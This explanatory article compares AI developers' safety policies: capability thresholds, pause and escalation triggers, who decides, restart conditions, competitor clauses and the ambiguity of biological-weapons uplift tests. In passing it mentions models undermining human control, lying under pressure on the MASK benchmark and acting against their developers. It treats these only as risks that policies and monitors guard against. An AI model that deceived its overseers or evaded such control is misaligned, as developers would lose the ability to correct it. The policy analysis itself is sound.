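# Automatic pause and escalation triggers in AI developers' safety policies, and the ambiguity of capability thresholds

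## What is an automatic trigger in a safety policy?

A safety policy, or frontier safety framework, is a document in which an AI company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. The policies deal with harm on a very large scale, most often from help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

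Nine of the twelve policies use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must respond. Developers check whether a model has reached one by running evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are multiple-choice questions about biology. Others are trials that compare how well people do with and without the model. If the model has reached the threshold, the response may be tighter control over who uses it, or better protection for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief who copies them can run the model and train its refusals away. The response may also be an escalation, which means closer testing, stricter safeguards or referring the decision to a more senior body, or a pause, which temporarily stops training, use inside the company or release.

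An if-then commitment is a developer's promise, made in advance, to take a specified action if a specified condition holds. The trigger is the condition together with the rule for deciding whether it holds. A trigger is automatic if the action follows from a measurement or an event without anyone making a further decision about whether to act.

Developers want to limit harm, but they test what a model can do. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a guide from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, therefore treats capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider stating the risk directly, for instance by capping how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals do a given amount of economic damage. They regard this as the more principled approach, but it requires a probability that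 no test measures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that safety policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power.

### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which asked each developer to state what level of AI ability it could handle safely with its existing protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on. A good policy would name its limits, the protections it relied on, its testing procedure, its response if a model went past the limits, and some way for outsiders to check. As part of that response, the developer had to be ready to pause further gains in capability until the protections caught up. *RSPs are pauses done right*, which supports the approach, describes the central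 idea as "evaluation-gated scaling", meaning that a developer may build a bigger model only if the tests on the present one allow it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had adopted the first such policy a week before METR's proposal appeared, with METR's advice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories follow for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the day and ASL-3 the next step up. Anthropic undertook to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to meet the matching level. In Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement that welcomed British government interest in the approach, the company called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. (It has since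 replaced the commitment.)

OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu, as well as the three companies that already had policies. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety policy, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they kept most of that assessment for themselves. A company may go ahead if it judges that the remaining risk stays below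 its own threshold, taking account of outside testers "as appropriate". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 governments agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

### Why commit in advance?

Part of the appeal is that developers can put off expensive measures until they are needed. People disagree sharply about when, or whether, AI will become able to cause a catastrophe, but a conditional promise lets them agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects the danger soon can expect the safeguards soon, while a sceptic can expect to pay for little more than the tests. METR made this argument on the condition that the evaluations are accurate enough, and it depends heavily on that condition. In a false trigger, the developer acts although the model has not crossed the threshold, and if this keeps happening, the sceptic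 ends up paying for the safeguards anyway. In a missed trigger, the model has crossed the threshold and nobody acts. METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that avoided both.

A written threshold also gives the security team a target to plan towards. Security strong enough to keep out a determined thief takes years of hiring and engineering, so a company that waits until its model is dangerous will start too late. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to expand quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

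A company that first debates a pause after finishing a model will do so with customers waiting and competitors close behind. METR (2024) expected developers in that position to face "intense pressures" to reach a convenient result. Deciding earlier, when the model is hypothetical and no revenue forecast depends on it, should lead to a more honest answer. In its first policy, Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. However, an early decision binds a developer only until it changes the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, wrote in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment that voluntary commitments should not be expected, in the long run, to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He looked to regulation to do that, with company policies as a trial run.

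Competition also led to exceptions to the pause requirement. A cautious developer that stops alone may give a reckless one the lead, so METR's proposal allowed for a clause that let a developer continue if other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other remedy. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's exception was narrower and covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly towards imminent catastrophe. Under either clause, someone inside the company judges whether the exception applies.

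### The seven parts of a trigger

A complete trigger specifies the quantity measured, the level, the rule for deciding that a model has reached it, the person who decides, the action, the deadline and the restart condition. Karnofsky's primer gives a worked example that includes most of these for a "tripwire capability", his term for a capability threshold. He refined it in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), where he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in Anthropic and OpenAI.

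The *quantity* in Karnofsky's example is how far a model can help an attacker, through back-and-forth advice, to make and release a chemical or biological weapon. The attacker has to be specified because advice that is useless to a beginner with little time may be decisive for a trained chemist. Karnofsky's attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The *level* is a "substantial chance" of success, for example more than 10 percent, according to a footnote. The weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage. He doesn't define how much damage that is, but he offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated $13.8 trillion in lost output, as a point of reference.

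The *rule for deciding* is much harder to write. An experiment could nearly settle the matter by giving the model to people who fit the description, asking them to build and release the weapon, and comparing their success with that of a control group. Nobody can run that experiment, because it could release a real weapon. Karnofsky therefore describes substitutes that resemble it to varying degrees. Among the closest are laboratory tasks with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties. In a less realistic substitute, a human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel while novices attempt the work. This shows where advice helps most and produces transcripts that testers can turn into quick tests. The least realistic are simple sets of questions, the kind most developers were using in 2024.

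An easy test is informative mainly when a model does badly on it. A model that does badly on basic biology questions is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through making a biological weapon, so a poor score supports a rule-out, an argument that the model is clearly below the threshold. A good score proves little, because the questions are so much easier than the task. This was tolerable while models did badly, but by 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several developers had models that had set off early warnings or for which they could no longer rule the threshold out. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model might pass and still lack the dangerous ability in the outside world. But no practical way of checking would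 remain, so he argues for a decision rule under which the developer then assumes a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold and acts accordingly.

Whether a model is found to have reached any capability threshold depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability. A model that looks harmless may do far better with different prompts, extra training or access to tools. Anthropic's 2023 policy included this in the threshold itself by counting a model as ASL-3 if further training and other improvements would bring out the relevant ability for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

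The example has no *person who decides*. Karnofsky addresses it to "a company or regulator" and treats enforcement as a separate question, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to keep their boards informed and intended to bring in outside auditors.

The *action* restricts both deployment and storage. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which, taken literally, means deleting it.

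Safeguards have to be in place by the time a model has the dangerous ability, whatever the date. A developer that waits for the threshold before it responds is already late, and Karnofsky expects that development would probably have to pause at the first warning signs. Developers therefore set an early-warning threshold, a lower level at which the response begins. The distance between that level and the dangerous one is the safety buffer. In 2023, Anthropic measured this buffer in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It aimed to set its tests to go off when a model was still a factor of six short of the danger level, and it would test after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model would reach the warning level just after one test and grow fourfold by the next, leaving a factor of 1.5 before the danger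 level.

The *restart condition* is what the developer must show before a pause ends. In the example, the developer may proceed once it can implement the safeguards. Somebody still has to judge whether attackers "reliably fail". Karnofsky would give that job to a red team, which tries to break the safeguards and certifies them only if it cannot.

Triggers for other dangers have the same parts but leave different details undefined. Karnofsky's list includes a threshold for models that automate or greatly speed up AI research and development. A model crosses it by doing all the work of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or by causing, through any mechanism, a dramatic acceleration over the pace of 2022 to 2024. Karnofsky specifies the quantity and the comparison period, but each developer would have to decide how much acceleration counts as dramatic.

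### Degrees of automaticity

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at 50 percent on a set of tasks and a new model scores 55 percent. What happens next depends on how much the policy leaves undecided.

| Degree | What follows from the score | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | Training stops | When the restart condition holds |
| Presumption | Training stops unless named officers overrule the result | Whether to overrule |
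| Mandatory review | A panel must examine the result; training may continue meanwhile | Whether to stop anything |
| Full discretion | Managers receive the score | Whether to respond, and how |

Under the strict definition, a pause is automatic only if the policy prescribes a fixed action. A mandatory review is automatic in a weaker sense, because the score triggers an escalation but someone still has to decide whether to pause.

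Anthropic's first policy came close to a fixed action for one of its two ASL-3 dangers, early signs that a model could copy itself and operate on its own. The threshold was a 50 percent success rate across a published list of tasks. If a model reached it before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training and then analyze the result. If the analysis found that the test had been overly conservative and the model was not close to dangerous, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy with its board's approval and resume training. The procedure did not specify who would make that finding. If the model was close to dangerous, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.

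The policy had no such number for the other danger, misuse. A model qualified if access to it would "substantially increase the risk" of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in 2024, its staff wrote that strict pass marks for misuse were difficult to define with high confidence, in a passage reproduced in Karnofsky's primer. They instead set a low bar, and a model that cleared it would trigger a mandatory review, with expert discussion and a long reading of transcripts, to establish whether the risk was real. The AI company Magic has used a similar arrangement, in which crossing a set score on capability benchmarks leads to specialised tests for dangerous abilities and to safeguards, or to a halt.

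Google DeepMind's first policy let the company choose whether to pause. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", including more precise tests. xAI's policy is looser still, because the company "may" shut a system down if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes this wording as heavily hedged.

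Even when a policy fixes the action in advance, people make judgements earlier in the process. Someone chose the tasks behind the 50 percent mark, decided how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and settled what counted as a success. The judgement is more obvious with weapons thresholds, because the condition itself usually depends on a word like "significant" or "meaningful", and someone must interpret the test scores to decide whether the model meets it. Most commitments that look automatic are of this type, requiring the developer to act if the model has a certain ability but leaving the developer to decide whether it does.

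There are decent reasons to leave room for this. The tests are crude, and METR itself thought the right first response to a worrying score would often be to pause and build better tests rather than spend heavily on a danger that might not exist. METR also recognized a drawback: the developer writes the new tests and has ample opportunity to write ones that give the result it wants. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) counts conflicts of interest among the main difficulties with thresholds of every kind, and notes that companies may unintentionally underestimate a risk and so stay below the threshold.

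## What do companies promise to do when a threshold is met?

Most companies promise to keep a dangerous model from the public until they have safeguards for it. Their promises vary much more on whether they may keep training the model or using it in-house. METR surveyed twelve policies in December 2025 and found that nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi. Amazon, xAI and South Korea's Naver had conditions only for deployment, while NVIDIA and Magic had them only for development. Cohere, a Canadian developer, had neither.

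A count like this does not distinguish between different conditions for halting development. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are both on the list, but OpenAI commits to halting when a model reaches a defined level of capability, while Google DeepMind may continue as long as it judges the model's weights secure enough.

Companies also revise their terms often. OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025, appears to be still in force in December 2026, although the company is rewriting it. As of July 2026, the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's policy web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, was version 3.1, from April. METR's survey describes the terms of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA as of December 2025, and any of the five may have changed them since.

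### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and "AI self-improvement", meaning the ability to speed up AI research. For each, it sets two thresholds, High and Critical, based on how a model could lead to harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a route with no precedent.

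In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can itself carry out the whole process of engineering and synthesis once connected to the right equipment.

For AI research, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated research, and one sign of it is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is that an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and that this pace holds for several months. This second sign is unusually concrete for a threshold of this kind. But OpenAI correctly calls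 it a lagging indicator, because nobody could confirm it until research had already run at five times the 2024 pace for months.

Before OpenAI deploys a model, staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" set in advance. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed the capability threshold. Scores above them do not automatically lead to a finding, because OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were.

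Once the group finds that a model has reached the High threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, and the group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can recommend deployment, more testing of the safeguards, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the group's members and chair. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". A board committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision.

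Reaching OpenAI's High level triggers a mandatory review, and management decides the outcome. The required safeguards also differ by area. A High model needs security controls during development in all three areas (biology, cybersecurity and AI research), but it needs safeguards against misuse before release only in biology and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protections against the model acting against its developers' wishes, which apply to large-scale use inside the company. For AI research, security controls are the only safeguard listed at the High level. They protect the model from theft but do little about the most obvious way it could cause trouble, which is OpenAI's own researchers using it to build the next model.

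At the Critical level, the document uses its firmest wording, "halt further development". The halt lasts until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not specified any in April 2025, so nobody outside the company could know what the standard would contain. Read literally, the halt could end as soon as OpenAI wrote the standard down. Another clause tightens this by requiring safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development as well as before release, but the same leaders decide whether the safeguards do so.

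It is also unclear what counts as "further development". A developer might stop its largest training run but continue small experiments, or it might stop all work that makes the model more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the company's first Critical finding, which concerned the cybersecurity abilities of a model called Astra. It describes smaller-scale training under stricter controls while larger runs were on hold. OpenAI released the model two days after announcing the finding, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

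OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced a rewrite two weeks before the Astra finding. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were by then approaching or reaching thresholds in a document that mostly dated back to 2023. (Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had been involved in a security incident with OpenAI's models that summer.) In a May 2026 document that matches its practices to new legal duties, OpenAI (2026) states that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

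OpenAI has also added rules that do not depend on the High or Critical thresholds. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitoring of training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The framework's thresholds have no similar deadline or presumption in favour of stopping. However, the monitoring rule applies to a model's behaviour during a particular run, and a model could cross a capability threshold without triggering it.

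OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further by proposing that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The eventual aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Under such a rule, the company would have to justify itself even if no test had come out badly. For now the proposal is a set of early guidelines, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, arranges safeguards by stage, with sandboxes for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

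### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and response plans

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a Critical Capability Level as the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets these levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these covers a model that is stealthy enough, and aware enough of its own situation, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

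Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release, and tests a later version if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. The company can skip the full assessment for some releases. For example, it may give a model to a few trusted testers without one if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had a critical ability.

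Google sets an alert threshold for each Critical Capability Level to give early warning. The alert should go off if a model might reach that dangerous level before the next full assessment. It can draw on test results, expert opinion and other information, so the threshold need not be a number. When a model reaches the threshold, Google "will" assess how close the model is to the dangerous level, and that assessment informs a response plan.

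The commitment is firm up to that point, but it leaves the contents of the plan open. Google says that most plans will centre on safeguards. But if it finds that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level, the plan "may include updating the alert threshold". Updating the threshold is sensible if the test was too easy, but it risks the problem that METR saw in letting developers replace their own tests. The framework doesn't require evidence from anyone outside Google that the warning was false.

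Google divides the safeguards for a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level into deployment mitigations, such as refusal training and monitoring, and security mitigations, which protect the weights. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires the deployment mitigations "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For AI research, it requires them for external release and for "high-risk internal deployment", but not for further development. For all these risks, a safety case must support the release, and the "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable.

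Terrorists can misuse a model's advice only if they have access to the model, and Google considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient to prevent misuse by its own staff. A model that does AI research can cause harm from inside the company, by undermining its developers' control or by speeding up work beyond their ability to supervise it. Google therefore extends the rules to internal use of such models, though Google itself decides which internal uses are high-risk.

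Security is the only condition that applies to training itself. Google recommends a level for each ability, on a scale from the research organisation RAND: level 2 with additions for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI. A model whose security fell short would appear to be unacceptable for further development. But Google can also satisfy the condition by judging that its existing security is adequate, or that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The rules on accepting risk do not describe a pause, how one would begin or who would end it, though the 2024 version mentioned putting development on hold.

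Google DeepMind's framework is also vague about who decides. The governance section of version 3.1 names no body and refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". Under earlier wording, quoted in the 2025 comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans*, response plans went for approval to bodies such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the update as an improvement overall, but criticises the governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgement. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

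OpenAI and Google would respond differently to a model that transforms AI research. OpenAI would halt development at the Critical level, which it ties to a fivefold speed-up. Google would review high-risk internal uses and raise its security, but it gives no figure for the speed-up required. Google can draw on good evidence, its own rate of progress, as well as test scores, because it does not expect any outsider to put significantly more effort into using its models for AI research than it does itself. But a model reaches the acceleration level only when it "has been used" to speed up progress, so this condition, like OpenAI's lagging indicator, is met only after the speed-up has happened.

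### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and xAI

Meta makes one of the plainest commitments to stop. In wording reproduced by METR, Meta writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. Meta can therefore keep developing a critical model if it has adequate safeguards. At the next level down, High, Meta does not release the model. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios on Meta's list, such as small groups of low- or moderate-skilled people reliably carrying out complex laboratory work with dangerous organisms. The list covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not AI research, so a Meta model that automated the company's own research would not meet any condition in the policy.

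Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical, using descriptions instead of scores because, it says, these "offer important flexibility" while the science is young. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to pause both development and deployment until its mitigations are adequate. The policy says Microsoft "will" pause, but when that applies depends on what counts as "sufficiently" mitigated. Companies also define these labels differently. Microsoft rates a model critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known biological weapon. OpenAI reserves Critical in biology for new threats and for models that can do the whole job without people, so it could rate the same model High and continue development.

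Amazon promises that when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". It will not deploy the model without those safeguards, but it does not promise to stop developing it. Because evaluations must "demonstrate" the crossing, the commitment does not cover an inconclusive result. A company that had to rule the ability out before release would have to act on that result.

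NVIDIA's policy has no capability thresholds in METR's sense. Instead, it assigns a model to a risk category based on the model's abilities, its intended use and how independently it acts. The same model might therefore fall into different categories as its intended use changes, even if its abilities stay the same. METR counts NVIDIA among the companies with conditions for halting development, but not among those with conditions for halting deployment.

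xAI's policy comes closest to having a numerical trigger. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The 2025 version of xAI's framework sets two limits for deployment. For misuse, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the requests in tests that it ought to refuse, such as requests for help with weapons. For loss of control, it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to state something it has otherwise indicated is false.

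These limits are easy to check, and a reader can tell in advance which scores would fail. But the thresholds at OpenAI and Google concern what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, while the 1-in-20 limit concerns how often the safeguards fail in a particular set of tests. A model that could walk a novice through making a pathogen would pass if it refused often enough in the tests, and an attacker who found a reliable way around the refusals, or stole the weights, would have the model's full ability. The result also depends on how hard the testers try to trick the model. The 1-in-2 limit on lying is generous. xAI also describes the whole set as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which makes even the numerical limits a weaker commitment.

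### The terms side by side

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows give the 2025 and 2026 versions. The rows for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA give the position in December 2025.

| Company and level | Condition | Who judges it | Required action | What the action covers | Restart condition | Exceptions and qualifying words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Model significantly eases a known route to severe harm | Safety Advisory Group recommends; chief executive or delegate decides | Safeguards before release; security during development | Release; for cybersecurity, also large-scale internal use | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | May adjust safeguards if a rival's are weaker, on stated terms |
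| OpenAI, Critical | Model opens an unprecedented route to severe harm | As above | "Halt further development" | Training; safeguards also for internal use and release | OpenAI has "specified" safeguards to a Critical standard | As above |
| Google DeepMind, misuse | Model reaches the level for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | "Appropriate governance function" | Safeguards, safety case and adequate security | Release; security also covers development | Remaining risk is "acceptable" | Weighs rivals' models and the benefits of open release |
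| Google DeepMind, AI research | Model has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate a team's work | As above | As above | Release and high-risk internal use; security also covers development | As above | Security may match that of comparable models |
| Meta, critical | Model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Meta | "Stop development" | Training and release | Meta can mitigate the risk | "Uniquely" |
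| Microsoft | Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Microsoft | Pause | Training and release | Mitigations catch up with the risk | "Sufficiently" |
| Amazon | Evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold | Amazon | Apply safeguards, or withhold deployment | Release only | Safeguards are in place | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| xAI | Model answers too many forbidden requests or lies too often | xAI | Withhold deployment | Release only | Scores fall within the limits | "May utilize" the limits |
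| NVIDIA | High risk, given ability, intended use and autonomy | NVIDIA | Halt development | Training | Appropriate mitigations are in place | Category varies with intended use |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Capability thresholds, including one for AI research | Anthropic | The 2023 promise to pause no longer applies | – | – | – |

In every row of the table, the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the condition has been met. The restart conditions are the weakest column because, apart from xAI's scores, none includes a test that an outsider could apply. Most companies simply reverse the original condition, so the pause ends when the company no longer thinks the risk is too high.

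### What happens if a rival does not match the safeguards

Like METR's 2023 proposal, several of these policies make allowance for competitors that take fewer precautions.

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. If another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust" its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this comparison. The clause covers Critical models as well as High ones. It mentions no exception to the halt at the Critical level, but that halt lasts until safeguards meet a Critical standard, so lowering the standard could shorten the halt.

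A competitor's weak safeguards could also influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the exception. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds. This is part of the ordinary assessment, and OpenAI has to announce a change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's only when it invokes the exception.

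Google DeepMind compares itself with other developers as part of its normal test of acceptable risk. For misuse, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models, reasoning that if similar models have few safeguards, one more release probably adds little risk. Its security can pass if it matches or exceeds that of comparable models. Matching is enough for Google, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead, and Google does not promise to announce when it has relied on a rival's conduct. Google also argues that its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field adopts them, and says the field "as a whole" must take on the highest level.

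Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" could have a similar effect, though it doesn't mention competitors. If a competitor's model already gave a small group the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable anything, so the condition for stopping would not be met.

The case for such clauses is strongest for misuse. If anyone can already download a model that finds serious software flaws, keeping an equally capable one from defenders may do more harm than good. OpenAI tries to limit the exception to such cases by requiring that overall risk not meaningfully rise. But each company compares itself with a baseline that the others have just changed. Suppose one developer releases a model with weak protection, OpenAI relaxes its safeguards to slightly above that level, Google counts both models as part of the existing risk, and a fourth company then cites all three. Each could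 truthfully say that its own release added little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

The argument works less well for a model that might act against its developers. A competitor's badly controlled system does not make a developer's own system safer, so the two risks add up. Google's rules partly reflect this. They leave rivals' models out of the considerations for deployment safeguards on AI research, but still include them for security. OpenAI's clause applies equally to all three of its areas.

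### Scoring the promises

In the same study, researchers at SaferAI tried to measure how much substance there is in this wording. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations, the reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

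The ideal in the study is an if-then commitment in which both the danger and the protection are measurable. If the danger reaches a stated level, the company must provide a stated level of protection or pause development or deployment until it can.

Overall marks were low, with a median of 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent. Some company had already committed in writing to everything counted in that score, which answers the complaint that the criteria are impossible to meet. The gap between the median and the best practice was widest in governance, at 20 percent against 75, perhaps because companies can borrow governance methods from other industries while the science of measuring AI risk is still new.

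No company scored as high as 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. The paper concludes that the frameworks are more useful for improving risk management internally than for holding companies to account.

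Scoring of this kind can show whether a promise exists and how specific it is, and it makes it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise in a new version of its policy. It is much less informative about what a company will do. The authors list three limitations: written commitments may not match practice, the scores reflect whether a commitment is present more than how good it is, and scoring involves subjective judgement. A reckless company with a well-drafted policy could score higher than a cautious one with a vague policy. OpenAI later said that it paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, which is not among the conditions in its table of thresholds.

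Readers also cannot tell from a single total which promises a company got credit for. Anthropic's 34 percent combines scores for governance, risk identification and dozens of other criteria, so it doesn't show whether the company would stop training. Scores can also go out of date because, according to METR, all twelve policies provide for their own revision.

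## Why is it often unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Even a judge with no stake in a model's release often could not tell whether the model had crossed a threshold. The threshold may depend on an undefined term. The tests may be too easy, too unlike the real danger, or so imprecise that the same score could come from a model on either side of the threshold. A study good enough to settle the question may finish after the developer has moved on to another model. Most of the public evidence concerns biological weapons, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ran into these difficulties in mid-2025.

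### What counts as significant help

A model reaches Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, its May 2025 report on the model's tests, Anthropic specified that the comparison is with the tools available in 2023, but it did not define "significantly".

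To run a test, Anthropic had to turn that word into a number. It used uplift, the score of people with the model divided by the score of people with only the internet. Anthropic concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. It drew no conclusion about the range in between. Someone else could defend quite different cutoffs based on the same sentence in the policy.

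Even a numerical threshold can be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic described its AI research threshold as compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this might mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. In April, the company reworded the threshold to specify the pace of progress, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). In May, it also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the danger it had in mind.

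### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic had judged its previous leading model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far enough below the weapons threshold to release under ASL-2. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some of the weapons-related tests, and the company decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, whether or not it had shown that the model needed them.

The most realistic of the tests was a controlled trial. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25 percent and the Opus 4 group averaged 63 percent, each give or take 13 points, which is a 2.53-fold uplift. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

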